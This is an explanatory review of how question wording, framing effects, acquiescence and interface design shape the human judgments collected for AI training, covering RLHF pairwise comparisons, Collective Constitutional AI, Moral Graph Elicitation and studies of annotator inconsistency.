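# Question framing and wording effects in value elicitation for AI training

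## Value statements and pairwise comparisons as survey questions

Value elicitation for AI training means asking people what they want an AI model to do and turning their answers into training material. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, which requires a record of what people consider a good answer. Developers collect these judgments in two main ways. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two AI responses and says which is better. Alternatively, a participant writes or endorses a value statement, which is a sentence or structured text about what an AI should do or attend to.

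Whether the format is a value statement or a pairwise comparison, a person reads a question and answers it. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) points out that labeling data for AI is much like filling in a web survey. Survey researchers have spent decades measuring how answers change with the interface, which is everything a participant sees and does, including the question, instructions, answer options, order, examples and any drafted text. They call it a framing effect when different wordings of the same content change the answers. The stakes differ a little in AI training. A pollster might want to know the share of adults without health insurance, while a developer wants a model to learn a pattern from the answers and apply it to cases no labeler saw, so a quirk in the question can affect how the model handles those cases too.

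### Choosing between two responses

The standard method built on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early and influential version from Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model in writing. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In a variant meant to provoke bad behavior, they picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

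Other screens differ in small ways. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Anthropic's screen has an even number of points, so raters can't choose a tie. In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, Lambert writes that designing these interfaces is more an art than a science and that their effects on users are "not well-studied".

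The choices then train a reward model, a second model that reads a response and gives it a single score, *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of *r*(A) minus *r*(B). If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher than B, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot toward responses with high scores.

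The formula models a person as a slightly unreliable utility maximizer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general version, in which the probability of a choice grows with the exponential of β times its expected utility. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. The formula allows for noise but has no term for the wording of the question or the side of the screen on which a response appeared. If these affected the choices, the reward model can only treat their effects as noise or as evidence that one response was better.

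### Three ways of collecting value statements

The simplest procedure is to let participants answer in their own words. The PRISM survey asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to imagine instructing a language model, and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and should not behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes the answers, which averaged 40 words. It treats them as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered positions, because the median participant finished the whole survey, about 20 questions, in 13 minutes. Truthfulness was the most common request by a clear margin, at 49%, but some of those people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Open-ended answers also depend on the reader's interpretation. When two people independently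 coded a tenth of the answers for the values in them, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Voting on short statements avoids much of that reading. It has been used with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model from a written list of principles called a constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes how the model first learns from responses revised according to the principles, then goes through reinforcement learning with feedback based on the constitution instead of human choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults to use a modified version of Pol.is, an online deliberation platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants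 had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements, and they contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes in total. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, and rewrote others, 275 statements remained.

Pol.is then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the team scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chance of agreement across the groups *g*:

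$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and multiplying the groups' acceptance rates makes it strict. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accept scores 0.72, which would just have missed the cutoff of 0.723. The team chose that cutoff to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Finally, the team reworded each surviving statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". An instruction in that form is itself a pairwise comparison, which a language model answers. Both approaches therefore use pairwise comparisons, but people judge value statements in one and model responses in the other.

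In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) doubt that a vote for such a statement reveals any particular value, since two people can agree with it for unrelated reasons. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from a concrete case. Each of 500 Americans picked one of three questions a user might put to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a good response should consider. If a participant offered a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing the slogan protects. It could also ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admired. The goal was to list what the person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out merely practical considerations. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old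 friend looks for one that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the quiet reflects something they cherish. The software turned the list into a values card with a title and a short summary, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

Participants then compare values by each reading three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. After each story, they answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value clarifies what really mattered in the old one or balances it against other concerns. If a majority says yes, an arrow connects the two values' cards for that kind of situation, and the cards and arrows together form the moral graph. The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along the arrows. If people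 think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

### Four steps of answering

Survey researchers, following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and reporting that judgment in the form the question allows. Eckman and colleagues add that people move back and forth between the steps, since reading the answer options can change what the question seems to mean. People also satisfice, meaning they settle for the first acceptable answer. *Best practice versus actual practice*, an audit of survey testing in medical education, identifies a possible source of error at each step.

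Respondents most often misunderstand ordinary words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Defining the word in the instructions helps little, because respondents tend not to read instructions, especially when they think they already know the word. Pol.is statements have the same problem and provide less context, with no example of conduct to show what "respectful" means. The values card has an advantage here because it spells out what the person looks for.

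Comparisons require little recall because most of the material is on the screen, and labelers may not look much further. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. People answering in a blank text box tend to draw on whatever they have recently read or used. The interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation prompts people to recall more, but it also influences what they recall, because a request for a personal story brings up different memories than a request for a rule would.

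*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow what annotators read while they compared responses. They re-read a response in roughly half of all trials, usually the one they went on to choose, and rarely returned to the user's prompt. Mouse movements are indirect evidence, but these are consistent with annotators weighing the responses against each other more than against what the user asked for. In a "wiser" vote, by contrast, participants read a story that gives a reason for moving from one value to the next, and the researchers write these stories to suggest that the move is a gain.

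What people can report depends on the options they are given. A forced choice assumes that the person has a decisive answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows with a formal model that this assumption can fail when a person's own priorities conflict, and that forced answers can then misrepresent what the person thinks. Pol.is and the moral graph let people avoid a forced choice by answering "Pass / Unsure" and "not sure" respectively. Free text doesn't restrict people to set options. Many PRISM participants used it to distinguish what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which they could not have expressed with a single choice between A and B.

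### Errors, and answers with little behind them

Errors in survey answers can be random, with no particular direction, or systematic, pushing answers the same way each time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 90% of people would choose A over B, A's score is 2.2 higher. If one answer in five is random, like a coin toss, A still wins, but its share falls to 82% and its lead to 1.5. Now suppose two responses are equally good, but something in the question systematically leads 60% of people to pick the longer one. The reward model gives the longer response a lead of 0.4, and collecting a million more answers to the same question would make the estimate of that lead more precise without removing it. The lead is an artifact, meaning a part of the measured result that the interface produced and that does not reflect what people value.

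Some answers don't reflect any view. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when many people were asked the same political question twice, their two answers had little relation to each other, as if they had picked at random. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues apply Converse's idea to RLHF. They found a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

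Constructed preferences are less of a problem than non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no finished ranking before they are asked, and build a preference while answering, out of whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model, which one person scored at 87 and later at 54. The reply can reasonably be read as balanced or evasive. Such answers still carry information about what the person weighs, and if someone picks A in three contexts out of four, training on that as a weak preference is defensible. In practice, constructed preferences and non-attitudes are hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted their cases largely by content, reasoning that a greeting gives nobody grounds for a strong view. A careless click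 would also look the same in the data as a non-attitude.

The obvious check is retest consistency, meaning how often the same person gives the same answer on another occasion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports modest consistency, with ten returning participants favoring the same response three days later in 68% of comparisons. Even high consistency would not rule out an effect of the interface, because a slanted question can bias a person's answer the same way every time. A labeler who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will also look perfectly reliable. These problems don't show that most comparisons are meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences wherever one response is clearly better, and see the problem in judgments about values.

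### Lasting values or passing reactions

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% never define values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 3% describe values in a "thick" way, tied to the lives of the people who hold them. The 3% figure is less reliable, because annotators agreed barely half the time on whether a description was thick or thin, compared with 85.5% of the time on the question about preferences.

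Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes something as well as praising it, as "honest" does, and thin if it only ranks, as "better" does. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences are too thin to train on because they do not separate lasting values from impulses, fads, addiction and social pressure. One can try to clean the data, for instance by leaving out choices made under addiction, but deciding what to leave out requires a judgment about what is good for people, which the preferences do not supply. The record of a choice also omits the motive, so putting career before family looks the same whether the person was ambitious or afraid of what others would say. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), two language models each derived a list of principles from the same PRISM choices. The lists differed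 substantially in content but predicted unseen choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of free-text constitutions, which they think slogans can take over, and they want structured formats such as the values card. They also concede that thick models of value remain mostly theoretical.

The case for preference data begins with the fact, which Lambert puts at the center of RLHF, that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a similar idea with money at stake. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given only a person's past choices predicted 74% of that person's new ones, against 71% for an agent given the written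 instructions, and two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap closed when an AI wrote the instructions, so the information can be put into words, but people struggle to do it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that about 40 comparisons were enough to learn accurately how a person values the outcomes of heart transplant allocation, and that methods using participants' written explanations did no better. However, lotteries and transplant outcomes are more clearly defined than advice about an abortion, and both studies measure success by how well a method predicts further choices, which doesn't test whether the choices themselves can be trusted.

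If a developer tries both approaches on the same topic and ends up with two different models, the difference could come from the interface as well as from what people value. A labeler who clicks on one of two replies and a participant who spends a quarter of an hour with an interviewing chatbot see different wording and answer options, and they get very different amounts of help. Any of these could change the answers of people whose values were identical. Advocates of thick values can explain the difference by saying that the comparisons recorded passing reactions while the cards recorded what people care about, but comparing the two models doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the interface.

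## The wording of the question

Rewording a question can preserve its meaning, or it can keep the topic but emphasize a different consideration. Telling patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate is equivalent to telling them it has a 10% mortality rate, so if they decide differently, the wording must be the reason. By contrast, asking whether a chatbot should respect an adult's wish to talk about suicide emphasizes autonomy, while asking whether it should protect that adult from harm emphasizes safety. A thoughtful person could have good reasons to answer these two questions differently. Researchers often call both kinds of rewording "framing", but only equivalent wordings cleanly test whether wording alone changes answers.

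### Forbidding and allowing

In the classic test, from 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers seem to describe the same policy. Rugg assigned the wordings at random, a design called a split ballot, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

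Many researchers have tried to repeat the result, including the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in a 1981 book on survey experiments. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, review these attempts and conclude that the gap varies in size, and sometimes in direction, between questions and studies. Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis of the experiments still found a large average effect, with people more willing to say "no" to forbidding than "yes" to allowing. But the results varied enough that some new studies should find the opposite.

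Rugg thought that "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent", as quoted in Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask*. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attributed the effect mainly to indifferent people, who want neither to ban the speeches nor to give them official approval, and so answer "no" to either question. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this account. If 25% would allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them, as Rugg found, at least 21% would have said "no" to both questions.

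In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) asked whether the gap arises because the two verbs bring different attitudes to mind or because people translate the same attitude differently into "yes" and "no". *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman, 2006) concludes that the attitudes are similar and that the gap arises when people translate them into answers. Ten experiments showed that the leading explanation, that people with moderate views find "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both too extreme, accounts for only part of the gap. Answers to the "allow" question also have less definite meanings. "No, don't allow it" could mean banning something or merely declining to endorse it.

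An effect of this kind should matter more for votes on value statements than for pairwise comparisons. If opinion about some chatbot behavior divided as opinion about the speeches did, 75% of voters might agree that AI should not be allowed to do it, but only 54% that AI should be forbidden to do it. A fixed cutoff, like the one in Collective Constitutional AI, could then admit the first statement and exclude the second. The "Pass / Unsure" button helps, since it gives indifferent people a third answer. In a pairwise comparison, a wording that makes people equally reluctant to approve of either response has no effect on the result, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores.

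Kamoen and colleagues also ran experiments on a task closer to a labeler's. In twelve split-ballot studies, 1,619 Dutch readers read a text, for example one about organ donation, and rated it in positive terms ("personal"), in negative terms ("impersonal") or on a scale running from one to the other. For five of the 13 word pairs, readers judged the text more favorably when the question used the negative word. They rated texts as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal the text was than when asked how personal it was. The studies varied so much that the 80% range for a new study runs from −0.45 to 1.63 points, and for the other eight pairs no difference between the positive and negative wordings was consistent across studies. The readers were seeing each text for the first time, as labelers usually are with an AI response, so they had to form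 an opinion on the spot. A developer who asks how harmful a response is should therefore be wary of reversing the scores and treating them as ratings of harmlessness.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Other wording effects do not cancel out in a comparison. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain program. Another group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain program.

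Both programs save 200 people on average, under either description. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, which the wording sets. When the description is about lives saved, 200 certain survivors look like a gain worth securing, but when it is about deaths, 400 certain deaths look like a loss worth gambling to avoid. The wording affects the certain option and the gamble differently, so it changes which one people prefer. Part of the effect may come from what the sentences leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" will think it describes a better outcome than 400 deaths.

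*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, pooled tests of whether positive and negative descriptions lead to different moral judgments. The judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average, which would put the average person in one group above about 69% of the other. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, a study of how people label hate speech, note that survey questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. Wording should therefore have fairly little effect on a labeler checking a date in a response, and much more on one deciding whether a refusal was too cautious.

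### Similar prompts, different harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in existing ratings of AI content. They used PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts to an AI from 0 to 100. To find near-repeats, they used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The cutoff for a match was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers counted a matched pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for it differed by 15 points or more.

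By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain. A robustness check that applied the same cutoff to a much wider pool of pairs found 55% inconsistent. Also, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, so many of these people may have given different scores because they had read different answers.

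When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained in which a person gave the same exchange different scores, 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt, at 89 and at 15. Another gave 91 and 50 to a reply that only repeated the user's sentence. A person's scores can therefore differ widely even when the wording is identical, but these cases can't show how often that happens because the researchers selected only those with a gap of at least 15 points.

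To test the effect of wording, the researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms and judged three to be equivalent. In 281 cases, an annotator rated both prompts of an equivalent pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by adjusting boron levels and disabling the automatic shutdown.

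| Topic of the pair | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor prompts show a clear shift in one direction, of about 15 points. For the app, more than a fifth of annotators gave the two wordings very different scores, but they didn't agree on which was worse, and the average hardly moved. These differences could reflect personal reactions to the wording, or the ordinary scatter of people rating similar things twice. No one in PluriHarms rated the same wording twice, so we can't divide the 16.7% between these two explanations. Nearly everyone found the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, which leaves little room for a difference.

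One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some decisions are debatable. One of the app prompts asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the difference as surface wording. In a pair about self-injury, however, they treat a user's stated wish to avoid the risks as a real difference that should lower the harm rating. An annotator who applied the same reasoning to the app would be consistent but would still add to the 16.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs are few and that reasonable people could judge them differently.

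The pairs they considered non-equivalent allowed a different check, because one prompt in each pair should clearly be worse. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version of the same story. Such a reversal is hard to defend under any set of values, but it seems at least as likely to reflect a slip or inattention as a lack of views.

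A supplementary survey, in which 15 participants rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts, adds little. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair, and two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how so few people could have produced so large an average shift. Another part of the survey varied the question about a chatbot's reply between "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" A developer might easily make that change without thinking about it, but the reported framing results cover only the harm prompts.

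### Consistency and harsher ratings

The best-known figure from Ghafouri and colleagues concerns what happens after filtering: leaving out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Consistent" has a different meaning here, unrelated to rewording. The researchers sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and for each annotator *a* and theme *t* they calculated

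$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{ratings by } a \text{ within theme } t)}{\text{expected Var}(\text{as many ratings by } a \text{, drawn at random})}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rates prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts in general. Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because less consistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

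The measure may create some of that link. An annotator who scores every prompt about weapons between 95 and 100 has almost no variance within the theme, partly because the scale stops at 100, while a more lenient annotator who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Dividing by the person's overall variance only partly corrects for this, because a few harmless prompts scored near zero are enough to keep a harsh annotator's overall variance high. The ratio also makes someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about drugs look less consistent than someone who marks them all as dangerous, though the second person isn't obviously the better guide to harm.

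The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority's view of each prompt, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%, and only the sum of both counts comes close to 18.6%. Verdicts on prompts near the dividing line would also sometimes change with any random half of the annotators, so without a comparison to random halves, one can't tell how many changes are related to consistency.

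Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They reply that an answer from someone with no view needs different treatment from an answer that holds only under a certain wording, and that a bias toward leniency isn't the kind of noise such models are designed to handle. The point about leniency is only as strong as the correlation behind it. Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings. They reply correctly that systematic errors don't, and the reactor prompts are their best evidence for this. They doubt that inattention explains the results, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content.

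They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They argue that human judgments will still shape what counts as safe or acceptable even if developers rely less on preference data in future, as some people expect. They concede that no one knows how common these problems are across real datasets, or whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Changing only the question

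An experimenter can avoid many of these doubts by giving everyone the same values to begin with. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a simple game in which a van crosses a grid. Each move costs a little, coins earn a little, reaching the destination earns a lot, and hitting a sheep ends the trip with a large loss. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. There were three groups of nine people, who each judged 50 pairs, and only the question differed between the groups:

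- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking which path has the better immediate outcome and asking which reflects the better decision can produce different answers. If one path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination and another heads straight for the destination, the first has the better immediate outcome but the second reflects the better decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the total earned along a path its partial return, and how far the path falls short of the best possible play its regret.

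When asked about immediate outcomes, people chose the path with the higher partial return 65.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the neutral question (p = 0.016, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the wording had no effect). When asked about decision-making, they chose the path with the lower regret 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the neutral question. This wording had no significant effect, apparently because people were already judging the decisions when they simply said which path they preferred.

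In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that carry the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would make people give weight to where the van ended up. The question had no significant effect on that, but it significantly shifted choices toward lower regret, which the researchers had not intended. The decision-making question again made no significant difference, and agreement with regret was lower than for the neutral question (61.2% against 65.9%).

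Explicit training had about twice the effect of a few words in the question. When the researchers taught people to add up the score so far and then asked which path had the highest one, agreement with partial return rose from 53.7% to 75.5%. The researchers chose the question's wording by proposing several candidates and voting for the ones most likely to steer people, so it was not typical.

In this small experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 participants from the main wording test for failing comprehension or attention checks, and couldn't find a tenth suitable person for one of the groups. Their statistical tests treat each choice as independent evidence even though one person made up to 50 choices, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Judging a van's route is also very different from judging advice about an abortion. But these participants had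 all learned the same scoring rule and passed a test on it, so it would be hard to attribute the gap to differences in the groups' values.

### Telling people that they are training an AI

People's answers can also depend on what they believe the answers are for. In 2024 Lauren Treiman and colleagues published five experiments using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People who knew that their responses would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though each rejection cost them money. They kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers told them their responses would no longer train anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment to teach a system the norms they want it to follow.

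Whether an answer meant to teach the AI a lesson counts as distorted depends on what the developer wants to know. A person can enjoy a flattering reply and still not want chatbots to flatter everyone. An answer meant to teach the AI is misleading if the developer wants to predict which replies users will like, but it may be more useful for finding out how an AI ought to behave. For that purpose, an answer based only on the person's own enjoyment is irrelevant.

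People may understand the scope of value statements and comparisons differently, which complicates any contrast between the two. Someone who votes on whether "AI should be respectful" is being asked about AI in general, but someone who picks the better of two replies may be thinking about all the model's future users or only about the reply on the screen. Unless both groups get the same explanation of how a developer will use their answers, a gap between the groups could come from the difference in explanation.

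### Errors and different questions

One way to tell an error from a difference in meaning is to imagine showing a person both wordings side by side and asking whether they stand by both answers. In the disease problem, someone who picks the certain program when told it will save 200 people, but rejects it when told that 400 people will die, can't stand by both answers, at least if they read the numbers as exact, because both wordings describe the same program. With the speeches against democracy they can, because someone may sensibly want the government neither to endorse the speeches nor to ban them. An analyst who reads "no, don't allow it" as a vote for a ban has misread the answer.

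By this test, many of the wordings that developers use interchangeably are different questions. Suppose a user wants to lose ten kilos in two weeks. A labeler could, without contradiction, find a detailed crash diet the most helpful reply because it does what the user asked, think a warning about the risks is better, and personally prefer a third reply because it is short and friendly. This becomes a problem when a developer pools answers to "Which is more helpful?", "Which is better?" and "Which do you prefer?" and trains one reward model on all of them, because the model gives each response a single score regardless of the question.

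Ghafouri and colleagues consider "Is this response helpful?" equivalent to asking whether the response assists the user effectively, but they reject replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because it adds a second standard. They accept replacing "harmful" with "dangerous", while noting that the words may bring different things to mind. That replacement seems doubtful, because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. They also advise developers to replace broad terms like "high quality" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clear writing. Specific questions leave less to interpretation, but someone then has to decide how to weigh accuracy against completeness, which labelers do themselves when asked which response is "better".

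Rewording a value statement after people have approved it can change its meaning. The Collective Constitutional AI team turned "AI should be respectful" into an instruction to choose the "most respectful" response, and people could reasonably accept the first and reject the second. The original sets a minimum standard, which a blunt but courteous answer might meet. A model following the instruction would choose a more deferential answer over the blunt one, even if both were respectful enough for the people who voted.

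## Agreeing with statements: acquiescence and one-sided questions

Some people who vote for "AI should be respectful" would also vote for "AI should be blunt". Survey researchers call this acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, count more than a hundred studies that have found it. Participants usually see value statements one at a time, with a button for agreeing, so their answers are open to acquiescence. In a pairwise comparison, they choose between two statements, so there is no single statement to agree with.

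### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for acquiescence, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone they see as better informed or of higher status. The psychologist Jon Krosnick attributes acquiescence to low effort, or satisficing. People checking a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false, and someone saving effort stops after the first step. Asked whether AI should give medical advice, such a person might think of a friend who lives hours from a doctor and click "Agree" before considering that the AI could recommend a wrong dose.

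*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarizes an account by Knowles and Condon that places the shortcut even earlier. In their view, people automatically accept a sentence as they read it. Rejecting it takes a second, more effortful step, which people with little ability or motivation may skip.

Acquiescence out of deference should be weaker when fellow members of the public write most of the statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI, than when a company does. Acquiescence from low effort should be most common late in a session, since Eckman and colleagues suggest that bored or tired labelers may acquiesce more over time. This could affect Collective Constitutional AI too, because it asked participants to vote on dozens of statements.

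Acquiescence also varies between groups. *Clusters of cultures* reports more of it among older and less educated people, and more in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* links it to low income, low status and collectivism, a cultural emphasis on the group over the individual. A developer who compares votes across countries could therefore mistake a difference in how readily people agree with statements for a difference in values.

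### Measured sizes

The usual test is a split ballot, in which some respondents see a statement and others see its reversal. Without acquiescence, as many people should disagree with the reversal as agree with the original. In American and Chinese surveys covering 53 political rumors and facts, more people agreed with the original than disagreed with the reversal for all but one, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the gap. Less educated respondents again acquiesced more, but so did younger ones, which makes the link with age uncertain. One question, like a vote on AI, was about what ought to happen. Eighty percent of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the statement that candidates need not accept one.

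Saris and colleagues asked a broader question, which is how much worse agree/disagree questions are than the alternative. An item-specific question offers the answers that the researcher actually wants to know about. Instead of asking whether people agree that their health is excellent, it asks them to rate their health from excellent to bad. Earlier comparisons of the two formats had given mixed results. In four experiments within the European Social Survey, people answered the same three questions in two formats, about an hour apart, and the researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate

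$$\text{quality} = \text{reliability} \times \text{validity}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than from how they tend to answer a particular question format. A quality of 0.5 means opinions account for half of the variation in the answers.

| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, statements |
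|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Whom to admit as immigrants | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

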